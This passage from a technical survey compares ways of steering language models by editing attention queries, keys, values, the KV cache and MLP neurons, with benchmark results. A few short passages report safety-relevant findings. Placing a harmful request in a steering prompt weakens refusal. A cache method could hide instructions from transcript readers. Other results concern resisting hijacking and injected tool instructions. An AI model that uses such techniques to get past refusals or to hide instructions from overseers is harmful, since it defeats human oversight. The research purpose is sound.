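The table gives the team's results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column averages the scores on four tests of other skills: following instructions, science questions, everyday reasoning and grade-school math.

| Method | Corrigibility | Power | Wealth | Truthful, open-ended (%) | Other skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Stream | 2.79 | 2.49 | 2.10 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
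| Head outputs | 2.60 | 2.59 | 2.14 | 66.8 | 26.4 |
| Attention input, vector added | 3.01 | 2.91 | 2.25 | 81.6 | 16.9 |
| Attention input, rotated | 2.18 | 2.13 | 2.04 | 56.9 | 49.7 |
| Queries | 3.22 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Queries with SKOP | 3.19 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

SKOP reportedly cuts the damage to other skills by a factor of five to seven while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. On these averages, the loss falls by a factor of about eight in Llama, from 33 points to 4, and by a factor of about 4.6 in Gemma.

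Adding a vector to the attention input caused the most damage here, although it did very well in the DISCO experiments. The steering scores are close to those of Torop and colleagues, so the steering strengths were probably similar. Limiting degraded answers to 3% evidently doesn't preserve a model's skills.

The comparison between sites makes all the unprojected methods look worse than they need to be, because the team chose each strength to maximize the behavior, regardless of damage. In practice, a user could choose a weaker setting. The comparison between plain query steering and SKOP is more reliable, since SKOP preserved other skills better across the whole range of strengths the team tested.

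The evidence that SKOP keeps the steering effect is weaker for Gemma. In the main comparison, plain query steering scores 1.93 on power-seeking and SKOP scores 2.25. But in a separate test of SKOP's settings, the score without projection is 2.61, perhaps because of a different steering strength, while SKOP's is still 2.25. By those figures, SKOP keeps only about 64% of the gain over the unsteered model.

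#### Is the projection doing the work?

SKOP makes some steering vectors shorter, so it might help just by steering less. The team tested this on Llama at a fixed strength, averaging two of the skill tests:

| Edit to the 20% of heads with the highest scores | Truthful, open-ended (%) | Other skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Original vector, shortened to the length SKOP gives it | 64.5 | 36.4 |
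| No steering in these heads | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The remaining heads got the original vector in every row. Shortening the vector recovered only a few points, while removing the chosen directions recovered 33 points. When the team steered only these high-scoring heads, using only the part of the vector that SKOP keeps, they got 88% of the gain in truthfulness with 21% of the damage. The part that SKOP removes could also steer the model when scaled up, but it did much more harm.

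They suspect that the remaining control comes from moving attention among the focus tokens, though they haven't tested that directly. The choice of ordinary text had some effect. The average on the four skill tests was 42.7% with 4,000 examples of reading comprehension alone, 55.5% with the mixed set, and 26.6% without projection.

SKOP compared better with plain query steering in longer contexts. The team steered Llama to put its replies in quotation marks while it searched a long text for an inserted fact. At about 1,000 tokens, plain steering got the format right in 88.5% of replies, against 84.6% for SKOP, and both methods found the fact almost every time. At 16,000 tokens, plain steering got the format right in 36.4% of replies and found the fact in 72.6%, compared with 71.6% and 88.2% for SKOP. This was one simple formatting task on one model, so it isn't clear that control over sycophancy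 would hold up equally well in a long conversation.

### MetaSteer

The key edit cancels only because it adds the same vector to every key. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, train edits that vary with the token. They add LoRA adapters to all four attention projections in every layer:

$$\tilde W_f = W_f + \lambda_f A_f B_f^\top,\qquad f\in\{Q,K,V,O\}$$

The original weights stay frozen. The correction to a key now depends on the activation $z_s$ at that token. Writing $\Delta q_t$ and $\Delta k_s$ for the corrections, and leaving out the rotation, the attention score changes by

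$$\frac{q_t\cdot\Delta k_s+\Delta q_t\cdot k_s+\Delta q_t\cdot\Delta k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The first term generally differs from token to token, so it survives the softmax.

MetaSteer is closer to fine-tuning than to adding a vector. The user writes the desired concept into the prompt as a "steering direction", and the same adapters handle every concept. Jafari and colleagues trained the adapters on pairs of preferred and rejected responses for thousands of concepts, then tested them on new concepts.

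On AxBench, which is scored out of 2, MetaSteer beat the prompting baseline on all six models. It scored 1.55 against 1.32 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.51 against 1.05 on Gemma 2 2B. Its training pairs came from datasets by AxBench's creators, which may have helped. MetaSteer also controlled the language of replies better than the reference method on all six models, and practically tied with it on personality traits. In a short comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Jafari and colleagues report that MetaSteer beat SKOP by 2% on other skills and 0.6 points on steering. In their main comparisons, they adapt all four projections together, so the results don't show how much each one contributes.

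In the six main models, the adapters changed MMLU scores by at most about half a point. But Jafari and colleagues appear to have run that test without a steering direction in the prompt. If so, the test shows that installing the adapters does little harm, but it doesn't measure the harm from using them to steer.

Jafari and colleagues also tested 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, rewriting each as a harmless instruction and moving the harmful part into the steering direction. The adapted models complied with some of them, and the researchers warn that such steering can weaken refusal. They report running only the adapted models on these requests, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the adapters from the effect of splitting the request.

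## Editing stored keys and values

A developer can run the model on the prompt, change a few vectors in its key-value cache, and let generation continue with no further intervention. Residual stream steering, by contrast, usually requires adding the steering vector again at every new token.

The direct effect of changing one prompt token's stored value depends on how much attention that token receives, so it can fade during a long reply. The behavior may still continue, because later tokens also attend to the part of the reply that the edit has already shaped. Editing one token's key changes how much attention that token receives, but adding the same vector to every key leaves attention unchanged.

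A cache edit doesn't undo anything the model has already computed. According to *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), a model that reads a field in its prompt stores conclusions about it at later tokens and uses them to make its decision. For the assistant that gives in to objections, editing the entries for "Are you sure?" may come too late if the model has already recorded the user's doubt at later prompt tokens.

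### KV cache steering

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, used a cache edit to make small models reason step by step:

1. Build pairs of prompts that contain the same solved examples followed by the same new question. In one prompt the examples include reasoning written by GPT-4o, and in the other they give only the answers.
2. Record the keys and values at the last token of each prompt, in every layer. This token usually belongs to the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is.
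3. Average the differences over the pairs to get a key vector and a value vector for each layer.
4. Run the model on a new question and add the vectors to the stored entries of the same template token, with separate strengths for keys and values.
5. Generate the reply as usual.

The last prompt token's stored keys and values can be edited only after the model has processed that token, and by then the model has also computed the probabilities for the first reply token. The team therefore adds a neutral token, such as a line break, so that the edit can affect the reply from the start. Their published settings use a key strength of zero in nearly every run, so the results mostly concern value steering.

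The gains in accuracy were small. Averaged over six models and four sets of questions, cache steering added 1.3 percentage points, and steering the residual stream by Panickssery and colleagues' method added 0.3. Including "Let's think step by step" in the prompt added 1.4.

The change in style was much clearer. Replies from Llama 3.1 8B grew from an average of 156 tokens to 297, compared with 175 for the step-by-step prompt. The team also made vectors from reasoning written in five styles and tested them with 20 questions on a 360-million-parameter model. The replies had the intended structure 95% of the time for both numbered steps and causal chains and 90% for analogies, but only 35% for a strategy followed by its execution and 15% for annotated deductions. Half of the strategy replies repeated the word "Strategy:" in a loop, which the team attributes to applying the vector too strongly.

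Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache steering is more stable because the stored vectors are fixed, so edits in different layers can't build on one another. This is true of the edited entries, but each edit also changes the residual stream of the reply's tokens, and later layers process that changed stream. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, the method tolerated a wide range of value strengths. Accuracy was 53.7% without steering, peaked at 55.0% at a strength of 6, and fell below 52% at strengths above 8.

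Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without cache steering, and about 15 with residual steering. Adding one vector takes very little arithmetic, so most of the difference probably comes from the software that intervenes at each step. The longer replies also take more time to generate, which the per-token figures don't include.

### Why values are easier to edit than keys

*Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) tested cache edits for making models write more careful code. The vectors came from 30 pairs of code examples with the same structure and variable names, one with error handling and one without. Editing keys as well as values cut coherence to 27% at a strength of 1.0. When only the values were edited at that strength, all the output was still valid code.

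Pustovit attributes the difference to position encoding, which rotates keys but not values. If the same key $k$ occurs at position $a$ in one example and position $b$ in the other, subtracting the stored versions gives

$$R_a k - R_b k = (R_a - R_b)\,k$$

which generally isn't zero. With a rotation of 60 degrees per token, the key $(1,0)$ is stored as $(1,0)$ at position 0 and about $(0.5, 0.87)$ at position 1. The difference, $(0.5,-0.87)$, is as long as the key itself, although the content is identical. Adding it to another key redirects attention for reasons that have nothing to do with careful coding.

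The explanation is plausible, but Pustovit doesn't report undoing the rotation before subtracting, which would test it directly. Small key edits can be harmless, since Belitsky and colleagues saw only minor changes in accuracy at key strengths up to 0.4. Values may also carry more of the relevant information. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, swapping cached values reproduced about 54% of an earlier edit's effect, compared with about 14% for keys.

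Pustovit then edited the values in only part of the model. The table gives the average number of careful coding patterns on a scale from 0 to 9, at the best strength for each model (2.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama):

| Layers with edited values | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| First third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |
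| None, with the examples in the prompt | 3.67 | 3.80 |

The middle third accounts for the whole gain in Qwen and 80% of it in Llama. But in both models, the edit achieved only 43% of the gain from putting the examples in the prompt. Pustovit tested the edit on just 15 coding tasks and used the same tasks to choose the strengths.

Checking that output is valid is also a weak test for side effects. In another experiment, Qwen answered 200 factual questions with the relevant paragraphs in its cache, while a value edit made its style more formal. Accuracy was 72.5% without the edit and 73.0% at an edit strength of 0.7, but it fell to 40.5% at 2.0, the strength that worked best for coding.

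### Scaling values to enforce instruction priority

Developers usually want system instructions to override conflicting user text. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, do this without a steering vector. Their method, V-Steer, multiplies the stored value of each token $s$ by a factor $m_s$, which is above one for system instructions and below one for conflicting user text. The head output becomes

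$$\sum_s A_{ts}^h\,(m_s v_s^h) = \sum_s (A_{ts}^h\, m_s)\,v_s^h$$

so scaling a value has the same effect as scaling the attention it receives, except that the new weights no longer sum to one.

Suppose a head gives a system instruction a weight of 0.2 and a user instruction a weight of 0.8, and their values are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The head's output is $(0.4,1.6)$. By default, V-Steer multiplies the two values by 3.5 and 0.25, which makes the effective weights 0.7 and 0.2 and the output $(1.4,0.4)$. Applying the same factors to the attention weights would also rescale them to sum to one, giving weights of about 0.78 and 0.22 and an output of about $(1.56,0.44)$. With either method, the system instruction's weight is 3.5 times the user instruction's.

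Editing values instead of attention weights affects speed. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores the full matrix of attention weights, because moving it in and out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic. A method that edits attention weights has to build that matrix, while V-Steer changes the values beforehand and can use the attention software unmodified during generation. It needs attention weights only once, when it processes the prompt, to choose the heads.

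To choose which heads to edit, V-Steer takes the most likely first token of the reply and calculates how much each head's output contributes directly to that token's score. It edits heads in which the user's text contributes more than the system's. With grouped-query attention, it edits a shared value if any head in the group meets this condition. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing every head worked about equally well but raised the share of repetitive, collapsed replies from 0.02% to 0.29%. Editing a random half of the heads was much less effective.

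The first benchmark, Control Illusion, pairs simple conflicting constraints, such as a system instruction to answer in English and a user instruction to answer in French. Across four kinds of prompt, three models followed the system instruction in 4–18% of cases without steering and 70–92% with V-Steer. When the system prompt included an added sentence saying that the constraint must always apply, they followed it in at most 32% of cases. Editing the attention weights resulted in 58–79%, lower than V-Steer in every setting.

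IHEval, the second benchmark, is more varied. These are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B when instructions conflict:

| Task | No steering | V-Steer | V-Steer and a prompt stating the priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following system rules, single turn | 14.5 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Resisting attempts to hijack the model | 19.2 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| Withholding protected information | 11.3 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
| Ignoring instructions injected into tool output | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
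| Average of all nine tasks | 11.3 | 38.3 | 47.6 |

V-Steer combined with the prompt slightly outperformed a recent training-based method on three of four models. But by itself it gave no protection against instructions injected into tool output, a common way to attack AI agents.

V-Steer also requires identifying which text to strengthen and which to weaken. Zeng and colleagues located the conflicting phrases by matching known text. A simpler version that scales the whole system and user messages often worked nearly as well on Control Illusion, but it lowered MMLU from 66.1% to 57.6% because it also weakened the question. When the user's message was weakened less, MMLU fell only to 64.2%, and the model still followed the system message in 60.6% of conflicts. As with query steering, weakening every objection would also weaken the valid ones.

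### Raising attention to chosen tokens

PASTA, an earlier method, multiplies the attention weights of tokens that the user marks as important. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, get a similar effect by editing the marked tokens' keys. In its basic form, their method SEKA replaces a key $k$ with

$$k' = k + g\,Pk$$

where $g$ sets the strength and $P$ projects onto directions associated with text that is relevant to a question. It rescales part of a token's own key, instead of adding a difference between keys from other positions, which may be why it avoids the collapse that Pustovit saw.

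In one test, the model receives an old fact and a new one, with the new one marked, and then a question about it. Qwen3-8B favored the new fact in 39% of cases without steering, 56% with asterisks around it, 93% with PASTA and 99% with SEKA. Replacing SEKA's learned directions with random ones still gave 96%, so most of the gain in this model came from enlarging the keys in suitable heads. The directions mattered much more in Gemma 3 12B, where random ones gave 63% and learned ones gave 99%.

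*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refines the choice of directions and also tests editing the marked tokens' values. On the same task, editing keys alone did better in all five models, so editing values is not always the better choice for directing attention to a passage.

The two sets of timing tests agree on the cost of editing attention weights:

| Edit | Model | Time without the edit | Time with the edit |
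|---|---|---|---|
| Values (V-Steer) | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 ms per token | 10.4 ms per token |
| Attention weights | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 ms per token | 24.7 ms per token |
| Keys (SEKA) | Qwen3-8B | 0.55 s per prompt | 0.58 s per prompt |
| Attention weights (PASTA) | Qwen3-8B | 0.55 s per prompt | 1.58 s per prompt |

With ten prompts at a time, PASTA also raised peak memory from 28 to 51 gigabytes, while SEKA added almost nothing.

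### Adding entries to the cache

Instead of changing existing entries, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, add new ones. They run the model on a reminder, such as a description of a warm style, and make its keys and values available to selected heads in a few layers. The reminder never appears in the conversation. A selected head's output becomes

$$o_t = (1-\pi_t)\,o_t^{\text{conversation}} + \pi_t\,o_t^{\text{reminder}}$$

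where $\pi_t$ rises when the current query matches the reminder's keys. The reminder can therefore affect some tokens much more than others, unlike a fixed steering vector. The method stores the keys unrotated and compares them with unrotated queries, so the reminder doesn't become more distant as the conversation grows.

On personality questionnaires, Memory Inception beat the residual steering vector in both main models, and beat prompting in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the desired style changed partway through a conversation, Memory Inception made the new style exceed the old by 0.82 points in Qwen, compared with 0.53 for the steering vector and 0.44 for prompting. However, its replies scored 7.8 for quality, below the 8.5 for prompting. In Llama, the steering vector did slightly better than Memory Inception. The prompting baseline kept its original instruction throughout,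 so a developer who can replace the instruction should expect Memory Inception to have a smaller advantage over prompting.

In Qwen, the reminder occupies 5 of 48 layers, so each of its entries takes about a tenth of the memory of a prompt token. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use the method to hide instructions from anyone reading the transcript. They recommend disclosure and audit logs.

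### When to edit the cache

A cache edit makes most sense when the model's processing of the prompt determines the behavior. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested which behaviors work this way. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then had each original model generate replies using the fine-tuned model's cache. Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, sycophancy and misalignment largely transferred. Skills such as extracting data into a structured format mostly didn't, so a cache edit is a poor way to add a skill.

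Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, especially the last token before the reply. This supports Belitsky and colleagues' choice of token and suggests where to intervene first. But Loos and Eberle used a light form of fine-tuning. When they trained more aggressively or updated all the weights, the models relied less on the cache.

Sycophancy transferred more strongly when the cache for the reply's tokens came from the fine-tuned model too. A single cache edit before the reply may therefore only partly control the assistant, and steering the values of each new token could work better.

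If the problem is a particular passage, such as a retrieved document, the developer can edit only that passage's stored keys and values. *KVEraser* (2026) trains replacements for them so that the model continues as if the passage had never been there, without recomputing the text that follows. For a general instruction, saving computation is a weaker reason to edit the cache. A server can store a system prompt's keys and values once and reuse them in every conversation, so the edit still has to control the behavior better than the prompt does.

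## Steering MLP outputs and single neurons

A developer can edit single neurons inside the MLP instead of steering its whole output. Each neuron writes to the residual stream in one fixed direction, so it might be possible to change a behavior by editing only a few neurons.

### Neurons as key-value pairs

The MLP output is a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$:

$$m_t=\sum_i n_{t,i}\,w_i,\qquad n_{t,i}=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot z'_t)\,(u_i\cdot z'_t)$$

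Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are neuron $i$'s rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, and $w_i$ is its column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. The rows determine how active the neuron is on a given token. The input can change the size and sign of the neuron's output, but the output is always a multiple of $w_i$.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called each neuron's input vector a key and its output vector a value. Both are learned weights, unlike the keys and values in attention. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and had people read the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. The readers found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as fragments ending in "substitutes", and in the upper layers more were topics, such as TV shows. But hundreds of neurons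 per layer were active on a typical token, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction.

To interpret what a neuron writes, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, compared its value vector with the output vector $e_y$ of each word $y$. If we ignore later layers and normalization, the neuron multiplies the odds of word $y$ by a factor that depends on

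$$\exp\left(n_{t,i}\;e_y\cdot w_i\right)$$

For example, if $e_y\cdot w_i$ is 0.5, an activation of 2 gives a factor of about 2.7, and an activation of 4 gives about 7.4. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators matched 37% of the top words of GPT-2's neurons to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same decomposition.

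If neurons mostly promote words, MLP edits should work well for facts and for traits that depend on word choice. They should work less well for traits that depend on the conversation, because an MLP processes each token separately. For example, whether a model gives in to an objection depends on its earlier answer and the user's later challenge, and only attention can combine information from the two. But attention has already added information from the conversation to the MLP's input, so a neuron could still respond to the fact that the user is objecting.

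The earlier comparisons fit the prediction. ROME could change facts through almost any MLP layer, while MLP steering had little effect on sycophancy or personas. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) also tried to make Llama 3 8B more truthful with AlphaEdit, a method designed for editing facts. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA barely changed, from 40.3% to 39.9%. But AlphaEdit changed only one MLP layer, so larger MLP edits might still work.

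### Toxicity edits

MLP edits should work well for reducing toxicity, since the standard toxicity tests mostly detect offensive words. Geva and colleagues raised the activations of 10 neurons in GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

Later work found that toxicity depends on many neurons rather than a few. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO shifted almost every neuron slightly. Just over half contributed less toxicity than before, and the others contributed more. To test whether a small set of toxic neurons could explain DPO's effect, the team took the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched a toxicity probe and gave them their average activations from the fine-tuned model. This reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2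 Medium, but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

The team then imitated DPO by shifting many neurons slightly, each according to how its value vector aligned with the probe. In Llama, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as DPO. Log perplexity was 1.96, compared with 1.94 for the original model and 2.69 after DPO. Subtracting the probe direction from the last layer's residual stream did worse, with a toxicity score of 0.335 and a log perplexity of 2.72. But the neuron edit also reduced the overlap between the model's text and reference sentences from Wikipedia from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. The edit reduced this overlap in all four models, so perplexity alone understates the damage.

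Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, reached a similar conclusion by removing neurons. Setting the 500 most toxic neurons to zero lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They found that the remaining neurons can still combine to produce toxic words, and that a negative activation can make a neuron promote swearing even if it normally promotes harmless words.

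This is consistent with the success with 10 neurons. Raising a neuron's activation is closer to adding a steering vector, because the researcher can add as much of the neuron's direction as they want. Zeroing the activation removes only what the neuron was already writing to the residual stream.

Duan and colleagues therefore remove whole directions from the MLPs, with a method called GLOSS:

1. Run the model on 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, and find the main directions in which the MLP outputs differ at each layer.
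2. Score each direction by how many of its top words appear on a list of offensive words.
3. Combine the highest-scoring directions from all layers into one subspace, with projection matrix $P$.
4. Remove that subspace from what the MLPs write by changing their weights:

$$W_{\mathrm{down}}\leftarrow(I-P)\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

In Qwen3-8B-Base, GLOSS reduced toxicity from 0.452 to 0.253 and raised perplexity from 10.6 to 11.4. Removing a random subspace of the same size left toxicity at 0.462 and raised perplexity to 13.8, so the choice of directions mattered. But a simpler baseline, in which the model examines its own output, reduced toxicity to 0.243 with almost no change in perplexity. The two methods also had similar toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.245 for GLOSS and 0.248 for self-examination.

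These results support the prediction about word-level traits, though the edits that worked best were spread over many neurons. GLOSS selects its directions with a word list, so it would need a different scoring rule for a trait like giving in. Because GLOSS changes only the MLPs, attention can still write along the directions it removes.

### Editing before or after the MLP

A vector added to the MLP output goes straight into the stream. A vector $c$ added to the MLP's normalized input has to pass through the neurons first, and only their response reaches the stream. For a small $c$, Adila and colleagues give the change in the output as approximately

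$$\Delta m\approx W_{\mathrm{down}}\Big[\big(\mathrm{SiLU}'(a)\odot b\big)\odot W_{\mathrm{gate}}c+\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}c\Big]$$

where $a=W_{\mathrm{gate}}z'_t$ and $b=W_{\mathrm{up}}z'_t$. Both terms depend on the token through $a$, so the same edit has different effects on different tokens.

Suppose a neuron has $b=2$ and the edit raises $a$ by 0.5 without changing $b$. If $a$ was 3, the neuron's activation rises from about 5.7 to 6.8. If $a$ was −6, the activation barely changes, from −0.03 to −0.04. An edit before the MLP therefore acts mainly through neurons that the token has already activated, unless the edit is large enough to activate others.

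This may explain why the MLP input was the weakest site in most of Torop and colleagues' tests. A vector added to the stream between attention and the MLP has a more reliable effect because it stays in the stream and also reaches the MLP. The MLP's response can then strengthen or partly cancel the edit.

An edit after the MLP can also reproduce some effects of fine-tuning that an edit before it can't. If fine-tuning changes $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ by $\Delta W$, it adds $\Delta W\,n_t$ to the output. An edit at the output can add this term directly, but a small edit to the input can only change the output through the existing weights.

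An edit that multiplies an activation by a matrix can change the MLP's contribution separately if it is applied to the MLP output before that output is added to the stream. For example, if the stream before the MLP is $(2,0)$ and the MLP output is $(1,0)$, an edit to the output can double the MLP's contribution without changing the rest. Once the two have been added to give $(3,0)$, a matrix can only act on their sum. Adila and colleagues therefore also trained weight updates and stream edits together, forcing the two to write in perpendicular directions. This beat every alternative in three of nine tests, usually by small margins, and tied for best in two.

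### Fine-grained activation steering

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, edit single entries of an activation vector. Their method, AUSteer, can be applied to attention heads or MLPs. It works as follows:

1. Build up to 1,000 pairs of texts, such as a question with a right answer and the same question with a wrong one.
2. For each entry $i$, find the share of pairs in which it is higher with the right answer, $r_i^+$, and the share in which it is lower, $r_i^-$.
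3. Rank the entries from all layers by the larger of the two shares, and keep at most 100.
4. During generation, rescale each chosen entry:

$$x_i\leftarrow(1+\gamma_i)\,x_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\begin{cases}\alpha r_i^+ & \text{if } r_i^+>r_i^-\\ -\alpha r_i^- & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Counting pairs makes layers comparable even when their activations differ in size. The table gives average percent accuracy on five tests of commonsense reasoning and math. SADI is an earlier method that rescales whole heads.

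| Method | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Inference-time intervention | 59.0 | 81.2 | 80.2 |
| Mean difference in the stream | 58.5 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| SADI | 59.5 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
| Single entries in heads | 59.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Single entries in MLPs | 61.3 | 84.0 | 81.5 |

The MLP version also did best at producing replies that GPT-5-mini preferred to the original model's. On 200 open-ended prompts, its replies won by 22 to 34 percentage points, compared with 16 to 26.5 for the head version. This counts against the prediction that MLP edits are only good for word-level traits, because the quality of a reply depends on much more than word choice.

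Choosing the right entries accounted for most of the gain. In Gemma, steering random entries gave an average of 79.1%, less than a point above no steering. Using a fixed mean difference at the chosen entries instead of rescaling them gave 82.1%. The gains also don't seem to depend much on extensive tuning, because choosing the settings for Llama with only 100 examples still gave 61.0%.

The evidence that one entry can beat a whole head is weaker. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, editing one entry of a Llama head gave 74.5%, compared with 73.7% for SADI. But the team tried about 32 entries of that head, so the best one's 0.8-point lead could easily be luck.

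The edit can be large even though it changes few entries. The tuned values of $\alpha$ ranged from 8 to 100, and at $\alpha=50$, an entry that is higher with the right answer in 90% of the pairs gets multiplied by 46. The rule can also move an entry in the wrong direction. If an entry is −2 with the right answer and −3 with the wrong one, it counts as higher with the right answer, but multiplying −2 by 46 lowers it to −92 instead of raising it.

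### Steer2Edit

AUSteer has to intervene on every token, while Sun and colleagues build the steering into the weights. Steer2Edit uses steering vectors to decide which heads and neurons to change:

1. Compute the mean difference $v$ at the attention output and the MLP output of every layer.
2. Let $W_i$ be one head's output projection or one neuron's column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, and let $\mu_i$ be its average input. Score it by the cosine between what it writes on average and the steering vector, $g_i=\cos(v,W_i\mu_i)$.
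3. Ignore components with weak scores and set a strength for the others:

$$\lambda_i=\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i|-\rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

4. Change each weight matrix:

$$W_i\leftarrow W_i+\lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^\top$$

Here $\hat v$ and $\hat k_i$ are $v$ and $W_i^\top v$, each scaled to length 1. The settings $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control the size of the edit and how many components it changes. With $\rho=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a score of 0.6 gives a strength of 2, a score of −0.3 gives −0.5, and a score of 0.1 gives zero.

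The formula also shows how close this is to ordinary steering. If $h_i$ is the input to component $i$, the edits in one MLP together add

$$\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\,\hat k_i\cdot h_i\Big)\hat v$$

to its output. However many neurons the method changes, it only ever adds the one vector $\hat v$. The neurons determine how much of it each token gets. The same is true of the heads in a layer, so Steer2Edit amounts to steering with a strength that varies by token, much like Heyman and Vandeputte's trained rule.

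Sun and colleagues report that, at matched performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning. The next table shows how much some of the edits weakened the model's other skills. The safety score is the percentage of jailbreak prompts that the model refused, and "other skills" is the average score on tests of math, coding knowledge and common sense.

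| Goal and model | Goal, before | Goal, after | Other skills, before | Other skills, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Safety, Llama 2 70B | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| Truthfulness, Llama 3 8B | 40.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 62.7 |

The drop in performance ranged from almost nothing in the Qwen model to 16 points in the largest Llama model, whose accuracy on grade-school math fell from 48.3% to 26.9%.

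The team also ran AUSteer on the safety task in Llama 2 7B. At AUSteer's safest setting, the model refused 87.5% of jailbreak prompts, about as many as with Steer2Edit, but its score on other skills dropped to 16.0%. With a milder setting that edited 100 MLP entries, the model refused 77.2% and scored 30.2% on other skills. Each method chose its own components, so the comparison doesn't show whether the choice of components or the form of the edit caused the difference in results.

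The truthfulness and safety edits mainly changed a few attention heads. To shorten reasoning, the method instead changed many MLP neurons across many layers, and editing only the heads had little effect. Reasoning length isn't obviously a word-level trait, although a model may prolong its reasoning partly through words like "wait".

In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the edit shortened answers to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, from 6,675 tokens to about 4,000. Sun and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable, but that doesn't seem true of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model got 44.4% right with the edit and 67.5% with a variant of the edit that barely shortened its reasoning on MATH-500.

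### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones called experts. As *MASCing* (2026) describes, a router scores the experts for each token, and only the top few run. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

$$m_t=\sum_{e\in T(t)}p_{t,e}\,E_e(z'_t)$$

where $T(t)$ is the set of chosen experts and $p_{t,e}$ is the router's weight for expert $e$. Some models also have shared experts that process every token.

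In a mixture-of-experts layer, adding a fixed vector $u$ to the combined output is the same as adding it to the residual stream. But adding $u$ to one expert's output changes the stream by $p_{t,e}u$, where $p_{t,e}$ is the router's weight for expert $e$ on token $t$, and has no effect on tokens that aren't routed to that expert. The developer also needs enough examples that pass through the expert to compute a reliable mean difference.

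Edits before the router can cause a different problem by changing which experts run. Even a small vector can replace one expert with another if their scores are close. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) steers toward a concept by deliberately pushing the router toward an expert associated with it. An edit for time-related content had an effect of +567% on its own, but only +41% when combined with an edit for geography in the same layer. When combined with an edit three layers later, its effect was +513%. The paper attributes the interference to the router, since each edit changes the scores of all the experts in its layer.

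*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that steering two experts worked worse than steering one, even when the two experts were in different layers.

Feng and colleagues also tested AUSteer on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.7% on BoolQ, from 93.4% to 97.8% on a test of cause and effect, and from 66.0% to 67.2% on a test of pronoun resolution. Fine-grained steering can therefore work in such a model, but the results don't separate edits to heads from edits to MLPs, so they don't show whether editing the experts is worth the extra difficulty.

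## Why safety-relevant behaviors may need a different site

The best intervention site for refusal, sycophancy or misalignment may not be the best one for humor or formality. Izawa and colleagues' three heads did best for most personas, for example, but steering the residual stream did better when they amplified safety-related traits in Llama. There are several possible reasons:

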